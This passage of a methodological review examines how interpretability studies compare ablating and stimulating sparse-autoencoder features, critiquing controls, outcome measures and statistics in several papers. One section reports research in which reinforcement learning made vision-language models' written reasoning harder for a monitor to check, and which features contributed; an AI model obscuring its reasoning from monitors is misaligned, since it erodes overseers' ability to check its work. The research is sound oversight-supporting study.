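The selected features did more damage than the controls in all eight cases, and in four more that used a third kind of SAE. The controls are necessary because the test includes only examples that the unedited model answers correctly. The reference accuracy is therefore 100%, so a random disturbance can lower it but cannot raise it.

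The controls do not show whether the selected features serve one task or many. The reported overlap between the TopK features for copying and for labelling implies that four of the five copying features are among the nine labelling features. These shared features may support any task that relies on earlier parts of the prompt. To find out, a researcher would have to ablate the nine labelling features and measure an unrelated outcome.

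Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found no advantage for selected features over random ones in most of their tests. They studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. They ranked SAE features by activation, zeroed the top 50, and compared the result with that of zeroing 50 random features. The table gives the changes in percentage points. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids.

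| Puzzle and outcome | Top 50 features | Random 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Sudoku, correct cells, after training by another method | −29.64 | −29.63 |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation over many features. Another possible explanation is that both columns mostly show reconstruction error, because the edited runs pass through the SAE and the reference run does not. This would explain why the columns are almost identical in the last two rows, and why removing either set of features slightly improves the ARC-AGI-2 results.

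The features' activity supports the same conclusion. In an SAE with 2,048 features, Rodrigues and Kang found 704 that were never active and another 1,095 that were active less than 0.1% of the time. If they drew the random sets from the whole SAE, an average set of 50 would contain about 44 features from these two groups. The other six would have to matter as much as the 50 most active features.

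Reconstruction error does not explain all of the results, because it should lower performance by the same amount however many features a researcher removes. On Sudoku, removing 16 features lowered performance by 3.1 points for the top set and 2.1 for the random set, a significant difference. Removing 32 lowered it by about 12 points with either set, far more than removing 50 or 64 did. A run with reconstruction and no ablation would measure how much of each loss comes from the SAE. Without that run, the tie between the top and random sets is weak evidence that the features are equally important.

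### Random directions

When a feature is just a direction in the state, the usual control is a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used this control in a study of Llama 3.3 70B. When prompted for text with a questionable tone or emphasis, the model sometimes outputs a request for clarification instead of an answer. The feature's direction is the difference between the average layer 40 states for prompts that led to such requests and for prompts that did not.

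Removing this direction from all 80 layers reduced the requests for clarification from 21 to 9 on 50 prompts. When the training and test prompts were swapped, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction of the same length left 19 requests in the first test and 23 in the second.

Equal length makes this control fair for addition but not for removal. Adding 12 units along any direction of length one moves the state by 12 units, whereas removing a direction moves the state only by the length of the state's projection onto it. The state has 8,192 dimensions and is about 12.1 units long at layer 40, so its projection onto a random direction is typically about 12.1/√8192 = 0.13 units long. Its projection onto the fitted direction is probably much longer, which would make removing that direction a larger edit.

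The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one half and 44 in the other. But even a tiny edit can change generated text, so this does not show that the two edits were similar in size. A stricter control would move the state along a random direction as far as the ablation moves it at each token and layer. For example, if ablating an SAE feature removes 3 units along its decoder direction, the control should move the state 3 units along a random direction.

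This mismatch usually favours the chosen direction, so a tie with random directions is informative. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear classifiers on the puzzle network's states, and these detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88% accuracy. Removing either the classifiers' directions or random directions had little effect on the solutions. A classifier can evidently read information from a direction even when removing that direction hardly affects the network's answers.

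Jalal-Kamali also stimulated the clarification direction, using strengths from −12 to 12. The share of prompts that led to a request for clarification rose steadily:

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The paper summarises this as an increase from 0% to 86%, which compares interventions in opposite directions. Relative to the run at zero strength, the stimulation effect is 46 points. That run is a suitable baseline because it uses the same local copy of the model as the edited runs. The original answers came from an outside service using its own software, although the local copy's answers received the same label on 48 of 50 prompts.

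This sweep uses zero strength as its baseline, and adding a random direction as a second control would be useful. At a strength of 12, the added vector is about as long as the state. If the two are at right angles, rescaling shrinks the original contents to 71% of their former size. A model with a garbled version of a request might well ask for clarification, so general disturbance could produce the same result as the intended effect. The opposite push lowered the rate to zero and the answers stayed fluent at both extremes, which is evidence against this explanation. Adding 12 units along several random directions would test it directly.

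Ablation and stimulation each need a control, because general damage to the model raises the measured ablation effect A and lowers the measured stimulation effect S. Suppose a feature contributes 8 points of accuracy in both arms, while the disturbance from the edit lowers accuracy by 2 points under ablation and 20 under the stronger stimulation. The measured effects are then A = 8 + 2 = 10 and S = 8 − 20 = −12, and controls of matching size give 2 and −20. If the damage simply adds to the feature's effect, subtracting the controls recovers 8 points for each arm. If only the ablation had a control, stimulating the feature would wrongly appear harmful.

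### Logits, probabilities and KL divergence

Even with good controls, two outcome measures can give conflicting results for the same edit. Suppose a model is completing a film review and only three words are possible, "wonderful", "awful" and "long", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows four outcomes for three edits.

| Edit | Logit difference, "wonderful" minus "awful" | Probability of "wonderful" | Most probable word | KL divergence |
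|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.67 | wonderful | 0 |
| Lower "wonderful" by 2 | −1 | 0.21 | awful | 0.47 |
| Lower "wonderful" and "awful" by 1 | 1 | 0.58 | wonderful | 0.05 |
| Raise "long" by 3 | 1 | 0.24 | long | 0.73 |

The logit difference changes only when the edit favours one sentiment over the other, so it is specific to sentiment. But it does not change under the last edit, even though the model would now write "long". The probability of "wonderful" falls by almost the same amount in the second and last rows, so it cannot distinguish a change of sentiment from a change of subject. It is also subject to the ceiling effects described earlier.

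The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's whole distribution over possible next words differs between two runs. If a word has probability p in the reference run and q in the edited run, the divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all words. It is useful for measuring side effects because it detects any change in the prediction.

Divergence is less suitable for comparing the two arms because it is never negative, so it gives the size of a change but not whether the edit promoted or suppressed the behaviour. Also, G = A + S holds for differences in a single outcome but generally not for divergences, because the divergence between the stimulated and ablated runs is generally not the sum of their divergences from the reference run.

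A logit difference also has to track the behaviour it is meant to represent. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" at the last token of a review. They checked this measure on sentences whose sentiment they had changed by either deleting the only sentiment word or adding a clause with a clear sentiment. The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions, where chance would give 50%. The measure is therefore wrong in about a quarter of cases even when nobody edits a feature, so a small or inconsistent effect on it may reflect the measure and not the feature.

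Measures of the same ablation can also differ in sensitivity. Cho and colleagues found that zeroing single-token features from LlamaScope lowered the logit of the feature's word in 88% of cases, and that the change exceeded 0.1 logits in 70%. As described earlier, nearly all such words kept roughly the same rank at the edited layer. These results are compatible because a logit can fall without another word overtaking it, and because they measured the logits at the model's output, not at the edited layer.

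### Accuracy and ratings by language models

Accuracy depends on what counts as one answer. In the maze experiments, Rodrigues and Kang set each of the network's two internal states to zero at every step and scored the solutions in several ways. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| State set to zero | Correct cells in the whole grid | Correct cells on the path | Valid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
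| High-level state | −0.8 | −2.7 | −32.5 |
| Low-level state | −0.4 | −1.4 | −8.5 |

A maze has 900 cells, and most of the answer consists of walls and empty cells copied from the input. Losing 0.8 points of cell accuracy means about seven wrong cells per maze, but one wrong cell can break a path. Neither state seems to matter much when the outcome is correct cells. The choice of measure also changes how the two states compare. The high-level state appears twice as important as the other by correct cells and almost four times as important by valid paths. The choice of measure could also change a comparison of ablation with stimulation.

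For long answers, researchers often use other language models to rate the text. In Jalal-Kamali's study, six models each gave every answer a label from a fixed list, and the study used the most common label. The judges were not told which model had written the answer. On unsteered prompts of the type used in the clarification experiments, their agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was calculated over six possible labels, so agreement on clarification alone may be higher. Leaving out the judge that was itself a Llama model changed no rate in the steering experiment by more than 2 points.

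The instructions given to the judges mattered more. They included a description of what each prompt was written to test. When the judges relabelled a sample of answers with identical instructions, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same, compared with only 86.6% when the description was removed. Telling a judge what the researcher expects can therefore influence the outcome.

Rating errors can leave the comparison between arms unbiased. If judges mislabel a random 10% of answers of each kind, every measured difference shrinks to 80% of its true size, so the ratio of S to A stays the same. The ratio changes if errors become more common at high intervention strengths, for example because judges mistake confused text for a request for clarification. A study can check for this by having people label a sample from each arm.

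### Production, comprehension and fluency

A reliable outcome measure can support a narrower claim than the one a researcher makes. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes ablating a single feature for French in Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but could still understand it, and its general reasoning on MMLU remained intact. A researcher who measured only the generated text could have concluded that the ablation removed the model's knowledge of French. The comprehension test shows that the feature influences which language the model writes, while much of that knowledge lies elsewhere.

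The choice between these outcomes could reverse a comparison between ablation and stimulation. On prompts that normally lead to French, ablating the feature has a large effect on the share of French in the answers but almost none on comprehension. Stimulation studies tend to measure production. For example, *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one SAE feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched the output language with up to 90% success. Comparing that figure with ablation's effect on comprehension would mean comparing different abilities as well as different interventions.

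Production measures also need a separate fluency check, because broken text can look like success. If a researcher measures suppression of French by counting French sentences, gibberish counts as complete suppression. If the outcome is the refusal rate, gibberish may count as compliance. Under stimulation, an answer that repeats one word may score highly for mentioning the concept. Strong stimulation is especially likely to break text, as Louapre's sweep showed, so omitting the fluency check will often distort S more than A.

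Hardy and Padó built a check for unintended effects into their test. They looked for SAE features that detect grammatical errors, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and zeroed the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentence. They then required the ablation to do three things:

- make ungrammatical sentences more probable than random ablations did
- leave the probability of grammatical sentences nearly unchanged
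- affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, beyond any such difference under random ablations.

The experiments covered 13 grammatical phenomena in six models. The ablations often met the first of the three conditions but rarely the other two, and only one phenomenon, in GPT-2 small, met all three with statistical significance.

Their result for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small shows why the second outcome is necessary. Ablating 15 features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.021. Only 0.034 of the increase was specific to errors, because the same ablation raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229. Without that second measurement, the result would look like clear evidence for an error detector. For another phenomenon, the link between a question word and the gap it fills, the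 increases were 0.594 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.204 for grammatical ones, so about two thirds of the effect was specific. Comparing with random features alone would not have revealed this difference between the two phenomena, because both ablations clearly exceeded their controls on the ungrammatical sentences.

Researchers should measure fluency in both arms and for the control edits, either with a separate rating or by testing how well the edited model predicts ordinary text. Discarding incoherent answers before comparing the arms is not a safe substitute. The answers that stay coherent under strong stimulation probably come from prompts on which the edit had less effect, so the remaining sample would no longer match the one used for ablation.

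## Studies that ablate and stimulate the same features

Few papers ablate and stimulate the same features and report the results side by side. The papers that do this differ in their intervention strengths, controls and scores, and these choices can account for much of the gap between the ablation and stimulation results.

### Setting linguistic features to 0 and 10

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for features of grammar, meaning and style in Llama 3.1 8B. (An earlier version of the paper called the method SAELing.) They started with 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, and built 50 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair contains the phenomenon, and the other is a minimal rewrite without it. For example, the pair for the linking verb "to be" might change "My grandmother was a nurse" to "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

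The researchers then calculated two probabilities for each SAE feature, counting it as "on" if its activation reached a threshold. Their "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that the feature is on for the original sentence, given that it is off for the rewrite. Their "probability of necessity" is the chance that it is off for the rewrite, given that it is on for the original. Both measure how reliably the phenomenon switches the feature on, without editing the feature, whereas ablation and stimulation test whether the feature produces the phenomenon. The researchers ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two probabilities and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o check whether the top ten fitted the phenomenon.

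The researchers set a feature's activation to 0 (ablation) or to 10 (stimulation) while the model generated text. GPT-4o compared each edited text with one generated without the edit and judged which showed the phenomenon more prominently. An ablation succeeded if the phenomenon became less prominent, and a stimulation if it became more prominent. As a control, the researchers made the same edits to random features from the same layer. The table gives the success rates in percent. The paper mentions six features but reports results only for the five in the table.

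| Feature (layer) | Ablation: selected | Ablation: control | Stimulation: selected | Stimulation: control | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (8) | 48 | 44 | 12 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb (18) | 48 | 40 | 52 | 24 | 22.9 |
| Causality (22) | 40 | 36 | 32 | 20 | 12.0 |
| Simile (26) | 48 | 52 | 72 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness (31) | 44 | 20 | 60 | 32 | 46.9 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that stimulation has much stronger effects than ablation, and that all the features have clear causal effects. On average, stimulation exceeds its control by 19 points and ablation exceeds its own by 7.

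These margins differ from the effects S and A defined earlier because they are based on success rates, which measure how often the text changed in the intended direction. A single added "please" therefore counts as much as a completely rewritten answer. Adding the margins together also doesn't give the total gap, because GPT-4o didn't compare the stimulated texts with the ablated ones.

### A score that combines both arms

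The published score combines two normalised effects:

- ablation: (selected − control) / selected
- stimulation: (selected − control) / (100% − control)

For the linking verb, the ablation effect is (48 − 40)/48 = 16.7% and the stimulation effect is (52 − 24)/(100 − 24) = 36.8%. Their harmonic mean is just over 22.9%.

The ablation formula divides the margin over the control by the ablation success rate, which gives the share of successful ablations in excess of the control rate. The stimulation formula divides the margin by the control's failure rate, which gives the share of the control's failures that the selected feature turns into successes. This difference can reverse a comparison between the arms. For politeness, stimulation has the larger margin, 28 points against 24, but ablation appears stronger after normalisation, with 54.5% against 41.2%. If both arms used the stimulation formula,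 ablation would score 24/80 = 30% and stimulation would be ahead again.

A harmonic mean suits a score that should reward only features that pass both tests, but it has no sensible value when one part is negative, as happened with the simile feature. Ablating that feature succeeded in 48% of trials and ablating random features in 52%, a normalised effect of −8.3%. Jing and colleagues replace a negative effect with half its absolute value, so −8.3% becomes +4.2%. By their formula the score should then be 7.6, not the published 6.9. Either score is positive, although ablating the feature did worse than the control.

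The rule also gives a higher score when ablation fails more badly. If ablating the simile feature had no effect relative to the control, the score would be 0. If the ablation had succeeded in only 24% of trials, the normalised effect would be −116.7%, the adjusted effect +58.3% and the score 48.6, the highest in the table. A study could set negative effects to zero to report one number, but readers learn more from the two effects themselves.

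### How much of the difference is noise

The simile feature's shortfall of 4 points is probably noise. Jing and colleagues report 50 trials per feature, and with success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is 10 points.

There may have been fewer than 50 trials. All twenty rates in the table are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 trials. With 50 trials, each rate would be a multiple of 2%, and about half of the twenty should not be multiples of 4%. The paper also describes the results as averages over three features per phenomenon, which would usually produce fractional percentages. With 25 trials, the standard error of the simile difference rises to 14 points, and the shortfall of 4 points corresponds to one text.

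Even with 50 trials, ablation beats the control by more than two standard errors only for politeness. Stimulation passes that test for linking verbs, similes and politeness. With 25 trials, no ablation passes, and stimulation passes only for linking verbs and politeness. Stimulation's average advantage over ablation, 12 points, has a standard error of about 6 points with 50 trials and 8 with 25. The data therefore suggest that stimulation has a stronger effect, but they don't establish it firmly and are too noisy to support a claim about each feature.

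GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge is another source of uncertainty. Three linguistics experts agreed with it on 279 of 290 decisions about whether a feature matched a phenomenon. This is good evidence for the labels, but it does not show that GPT-4o can reliably tell which of two texts shows a phenomenon more prominently.

The instructions to the judge also defined some phenomena broadly. The prominence of similes included rich imagery and vividness, so an ablation could succeed by making a text plainer, even if it removed no simile. In one published example, the unedited model was asked for a sentence about winter and described trudging through a blizzard, without a simile. Ablating the simile feature made the description flatter. Jing and colleagues infer that the feature also contributes to vividness. This is plausible, but the difference in a single example could also be ordinary variation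 between generated texts.

### Why ablation looked weaker

Jing and colleagues suggest that several features jointly control each phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is ablated. Such compensation does occur in language models, but their follow-up experiment offers little support for it here. They found four features related to similes and four related to politeness in layer 26. They edited one to four of them at a time, with 200 ablations and 200 stimulations for each phenomenon.

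Ablating more of the selected features raised the success rate, but ablating more random features raised it by about as much, so the difference between the two hardly changed. If the four selected features compensated for one another, ablating all of them should have increased that difference. The compensating features may be in other layers, which the experiment did not edit. Stimulating more features lowered the success rate, for both selected and random features. The researchers attribute these trends to worse text.

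The size of the edits may explain more of the asymmetry. Jing and colleagues report the average maximum activation of the features they found, on sentences that contain the phenomenon. It is 0.35 at layer 8 for English morphology, which includes the past tense, and 2.03 at layer 30 for English pragmatics, which includes politeness. Stimulation sets a feature to 10. At a token where the feature is at this average maximum, stimulation changes the activation about 28 times as much as ablation does at layer 8, and about four times as much at layer 30.

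These ratios are approximate, because the averages cover many features besides the ones tested, and because the researchers normalised the model's activations before encoding them, so the intervention may have used a different scale. The results still fit the pattern. Politeness has the smallest ratio, and its ablation came closest to matching its stimulation. The past-tense feature has the largest ratio, and stimulating it produced incoherent text full of past-tense forms. That incoherence may also explain why its stimulation succeeded in only 12% of trials, since the judge's definition of prominence required accurate verbs that fit the context.

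Inactive features also cause asymmetry, because only stimulation affects them. If neither the unedited nor the ablated text contains a simile, GPT-4o has little to compare and may choose almost at random. The simile ablation rates of 48% and 52% look like near-random choices.

The same problem weakens the ablation control. Zeroing random features usually changes nothing, so the control's success rate mostly reflects variation between generated texts. Setting random features to 10 always disturbs the model, so the stimulation control corrects for general damage, which the ablation control barely tests for.

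A fairer comparison would use prompts that reliably produce the phenomenon, ablate the feature where it is active, and double its activation at the same tokens. A separate set of prompts that don't normally produce the phenomenon could test whether stimulation introduces it.

Ablating and stimulating groups of features reduces the problem of backups. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups SAE features that are active together into components. Some components represent concepts, such as a country, and others represent relations, such as "capital city of". Ablating components changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying them produced counterfactual answers. The components captured concepts and relations more completely than individual features did.

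The two results may still be hard to compare, because losing an answer and gaining a particular new one are different outcomes. Suppose a model correctly answers "Paris" to a question about France. An ablation can remove that answer by making almost any other word more likely than "Paris", but amplifying a component for China has to make the model answer "Beijing". If ablation succeeds more often, that may be because its target is easier. Both edits could instead be measured by the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Beijing".

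### Suppression against amplification

Some studies only compare suppressing a feature with amplifying it. A widely discussed example is *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025). They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing and then asked whether it was conscious. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of runs when they suppressed features related to deception and role-play, and in 16% when they amplified the same features.

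The total gap is 16 − 96 = −80 points, so the answer depends strongly on the setting of these features. As in the earlier refusal example, the gap alone doesn't show which edit is responsible. The table gives A and S, in percentage points, for two hypothetical rates in the unedited model.

| Claims without an edit | A | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −6 | −74 | −80 |
| 20% | −76 | −4 | −80 |

In the first row, the model nearly always claims to be conscious after this prompt, and amplifying the features stops the claim. The features' natural activations have little effect. In the second row, the model usually denies being conscious, and suppressing the features removes the denial. Only the second case would support the suggestion that deception features ordinarily hold back such claims, and only if the suppression did no more than remove the features' natural activations. An edit that pushes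 the state past zero in the opposite direction could produce the claim even if the model doesn't normally use the features to deny being conscious.

The feature labels are open to question too, since a feature associated with deception or role-play may also affect how readily the model says yes to a question, or how it talks about itself in general. Intervening on random features at the same strengths would show how much any similar disturbance changes the answer. Asking questions whose true answer is known to be "no" would detect a general tendency to say yes. No version of this contrast can show whether the model's claims are true, because the interventions change what the model writes and provide no independent measure of experience.

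### Scaling by equal amounts

Ablation and stimulation edits can be made equal in size. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the activations of selected features by 0.2 for partial ablation and by 1.8 for stimulation. An activation of 3 would therefore fall to 0.6 or rise to 5.4, a change of 2.4 either way. They added only this change to the model's state, which left the SAE's reconstruction error in place.

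Mao and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can make this reasoning less useful to someone checking it. In one training run on safety questions, the reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852, while a measure of how well a monitor could assess the reasoning fell from 0.648 to 0.394. The researchers suspected that features responding to stock phrases, such as "Identify the object that is the subject of the question", contributed to this decline. They selected the 20 features in each layer most strongly associated with such phrases.

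To measure the effect, GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning without seeing the image and judged whether the reasoning gave enough evidence to check the answer. A separate procedure, using other models, supplied the reference labels. The score is the share of adequate reasoning that GPT-4o judged correctly, multiplied by the same share for inadequate reasoning. Shares of 80% and 70% give a score of 0.56, and coin flips would give 0.25 on average.

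Mao and colleagues ablated the features in the version of the model after reinforcement learning, to see whether the reasoning became easier to assess. They stimulated the features in the version before reinforcement learning, to see whether the reasoning became harder to assess. The table shows the scores from their pilot study.

| Version and edit | No edit | Selected features | Random features |
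|---|---|---|---|
| After training, activations × 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.756 | 0.638 |
| Before training, activations × 1.8 | 0.842 | 0.748 | 0.704 |

The random-feature control supports the ablation result but not the stimulation result. Reducing the selected features raises the score by 0.174, and increasing them lowers it by 0.094, as expected if these features make reasoning harder to assess. Reducing random features also raises the score, by 0.056, so 0.118 of the improvement is specific to the selected features. Increasing random features lowers the score by 0.138, more than increasing the selected ones does.

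On the two main datasets, ablating the selected features improved the score by 0.113 and 0.093 more than ablating random ones. Stimulating them lowered it only slightly more than the random control did. Mao and colleagues conclude that the features contribute to the problem but are not sufficient to cause it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the difference between the arms has other possible causes. Training changes both the model and the reasoning it writes, so the features may be active less often before training, which would leave less for scaling to amplify. The starting scores also differ, at 0.582 and 0.842, so the same effect may change the score by different amounts. Multiplying by 0.2 and 1.8 produces edits of equal size only within one model, on the same input. To establish an asymmetry, the researchers would have to apply both edits to each version of the model.

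The controls match the number of features and the scaling factor, but apparently not how active the features are. Each SAE has 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time. If all features were equally active, a random set of 20 would include an active one at only about one token in seven, so the random edits were probably much smaller than the selected ones. The random stimulation in the pilot still lowered the score by 0.138, which is surprising for such small edits. The score may vary considerably whenever the model writes slightly different text. Testing several random sets would show how much it varies.

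People also assessed the ablations, without knowing which edit had produced which text, on 80 prompts per dataset. In one dataset, ablating the selected features gave a pass rate for grounding the reasoning in the image that was 14 points (11 prompts) higher than under the random control. In the other, the pass rate for how easily the reasoning could be audited was 12.5 points (10 prompts) higher. Other differences were smaller, and some favored the random control, including fluency in the first dataset, which was 7.5 points lower when the selected features were ablated. The human assessment had no stimulation arm, so it supports the ablation result but does not help explain the gap.

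### Replacing ablation with negative steering

*Many Are My Names* examined how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant character, assigned personas such as a dog or a factory robot, and characters in stories. The study dropped ablation after the preliminary check described earlier, in which ablating a feature rarely changed the behaviour linked to it, though the researchers give no figures. They point to the repetition of information across tokens, and note that an SAE may also split one concept over several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. They conclude that ablation understates a feature's role.

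How to interpret a small ablation effect depends on the question. Ablating one feature can correctly show that the model loses little without it, but it is a poor test of what a whole group of related features does. If the researchers used steering to link the feature to the behaviour, a disagreement between steering and ablation is no evidence that ablation is the one at fault. Ablating the whole group at every token would test redundancy better than replacing ablation with another method.

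The study instead steered in both directions, adding or subtracting the feature's decoder direction at every token, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation. Subtracting the direction differs greatly from ablating the feature. The table shows the activation each edit produces for a feature with a maximum of 12.

| Edit | Natural activation 0 | Natural activation 3 | Natural activation 12 |
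|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract twice the maximum | −24 | −21 | −12 |
| Add twice the maximum | 24 | 27 | 36 |

SAE activations are never naturally negative, so the negative edit produces states that the feature could not. Its effect relative to an ablation is largest where the feature is inactive, because an ablation there would do nothing. If subtracting the direction changes the text, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model may not have been using the feature. The comparison between the two steered runs also includes neither the natural nor the ablated activation. The study acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its usual states, and interprets only the direction and consistency of the effects.

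Its random control shows why such a limit is necessary. For each feature, a language model judged 72 steered texts in six groups of 12. A feature passed if at least 10 texts in each of two groups showed the same effect. Of 50 random directions tested per layer at comparable strengths, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. A consistent change under strong steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaningful role.

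The kind of change was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no coherent effect across most groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. None of the 86 random directions made a persona behave like the default assistant, whereas three or four would be expected to at the selected features' rate for each layer. This is some evidence that the selected features have a specific effect, though the numbers are small.

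A further experiment used much weaker edits, of a quarter and a half of the typical maximum activation. It tested 11 features that make text more literary when added and more assistant-like when subtracted. The researchers measured whether each edit moved the model's internal state towards its average state as a persona or as the assistant, rather than judging text. They subtracted the movement expected from random SAE features that point equally far in the same direction. At most of the later layers, all 11 features moved the state towards the personas when added and towards the assistant when subtracted. This makes it less likely that the results from stronger edits come only from the extreme strength of those edits, although a shift in the internal state does not necessarily change behaviour.

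Ablation could still have been informative for some of these features. One was active in every story sample and in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples. Subtracting it made the model write like an assistant attempting a story. Zeroing it on the story prompts would have tested whether its natural activation contributes to the storytelling. A null result would have been hard to interpret, because other parts of the model might have compensated, but an effect would have been stronger evidence of the feature's normal role than any steering result.

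### Choosing features before editing them

Comparing ablation with stimulation also depends on how researchers choose the features. Jing and colleagues and the persona study started with features whose activity differed between kinds of text. Guo and colleagues tested whether scores based on such differences predict the effects of edits.

They explain why the scores can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose features X and Y always have equal activations in ordinary text. A model's output could be 2X, 2Y or X + Y. All three models give the same output on every ordinary prompt, so any score calculated from activations and outputs is also the same. But if both activations are 3, ablating X lowers the output by 6, 0 or 3 respectively, and doubling X raises it by the same amount. To distinguish the three models, a researcher has to edit a feature or calculate how sensitive the output is to each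 one.

Guo and colleagues compared two predictions of an edit's effect. One was the slope-based prediction described earlier, and the other came from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relation between a feature's activation and the model's output across prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, the slope-based prediction had the right sign for 91% to 97%, compared with only 17% to 35% for the probe's prediction.

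The probe's result looks worse than chance, since guessing would be right half the time. This may be partly because the probe reads only the final token. If a feature is active earlier in the prompt but inactive at the end, the probe predicts no change, which can't match an increase or a decrease. The probe also greatly overestimated the size of effects, with predictions typically tens to hundreds of times larger than those from the slope.

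For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B predicts "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A discovery method ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Ablating the feature ranked first hardly changed the probability, although that edit was four times as large.

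Guo and colleagues label this example as post hoc because they wrote the rule for selecting it after seeing the overall results, and no other case satisfied the rule. The example therefore only illustrates a mismatch, and the evidence for how often mismatches occur comes from the results across four combinations of model and SAE. The label is useful because researchers comparing two edits can search many features, prompts, strengths and outcomes for a striking case.

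The study also used separate prompts to choose features (7,063 prompts) and to measure the effects of editing them (1,755 prompts). On the measurement prompts, sets of features selected by their predicted effects had larger average ablation effects, regardless of sign, than sets selected by correlations, rank tests or probes. Predicted effects also identified the feature with the strongest response to steering more often than the discovery scores did.

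However, a predicted effect applies only to one particular edit. The effect of ablation depends on both the feature's activation and the output's sensitivity to it, while the effect of a fixed addition depends only on the sensitivity. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and a slope of 0.1 logits per unit, and another has an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.4. Ablation lowers the logit by 1.0 for the first feature and 0.4 for the second, while adding 3 units raises it by 0.3 and 1.2. A researcher who selects the best feature for ablation will choose the first and find that ablation has the larger effect, while one who selects the best feature for addition will choose the second and find the opposite. Doubling the activation avoids this particular bias in the linear case.

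## Tests against known features and natural contrasts

In most experiments on features, researchers don't know what a correct edit would have done, so they can mistake a flaw in the edit for a property of the model. Some studies avoid this by checking their edits against an independent standard. The standard can be a small network whose features the researchers chose, a set of features calculated from labelled data, or the natural difference in behaviour between two inputs.

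### A toy network with known features

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 numbers into 8 and then recover them. Each number is a true feature that is zero on 95% of inputs, so the network can give the features overlapping directions, as in superposition. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important.

Bal then trained two SAEs with 128 features each on the compressed states. One allows 4 active features at a time and works well, while the other allows 13 and is deliberately weak. For each true feature, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, presented inputs that contained only the true feature, and set the SAE feature to zero. If the match is good, the network's output for the true feature should fall and its other outputs should hardly change.

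In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect because the matched feature was inactive in all 500 test samples. In the better SAE, this happened for 2 of 22. Since activation depends on the encoder, an SAE feature can point in the right direction but never activate for the concept it seems to represent.

The paper's abstract describes the 17 as features that had passed a standard recovery test of at least 0.90 cosine similarity. This seems wrong for nearly all of them. In this type of weak SAE, only about 11% of true features, or two or three out of 22, had a match that close, and Bal mentions just one inactive match that passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure, 18 of the weak SAE's matches passed, and 3 of those were inactive. The better SAE again had 2 inactive matches out of 22. The weak SAE's rate of inactive matches therefore varies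 greatly between training runs, and the rerun is the better guide to features that look well matched.

All five inactive matches in the rerun had the same cause. The toy network sometimes stores two features along one line with opposite signs, so that a state of +2 represents feature 1 and a state of −2 represents feature 8. An SAE feature that points in the positive direction activates for feature 1 but not for feature 8, because its activation cannot be negative. Ablating it on an input with feature 8 therefore does nothing. But pushing the state in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The ratios for the other four matches were between 143 and 261.

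In these cases, the ablation effect A is zero and the stimulation effect S is large, although the network certainly represents the feature. The gap can be explained without backup. The matching method may contribute to it, because Bal ignored the sign when looking for the closest direction. Bal would therefore not have tested an SAE feature that pointed the right way but matched slightly less well, and ablating such a feature might have had the expected effect.

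A sign error can also hide an effect. An early version of Bal's stimulation test always pushed in the positive direction. On a small test model whose SAE feature pointed the opposite way from the true feature, the measured effect was exactly zero, because the push made the output negative and the network's last step turns negative outputs into zero. In a language model, the same mistake could produce a false null result when the outcome is already at its floor, such as a refusal rate of 0%.

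Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a reasonably close match, even with a threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### Features calculated from labelled data

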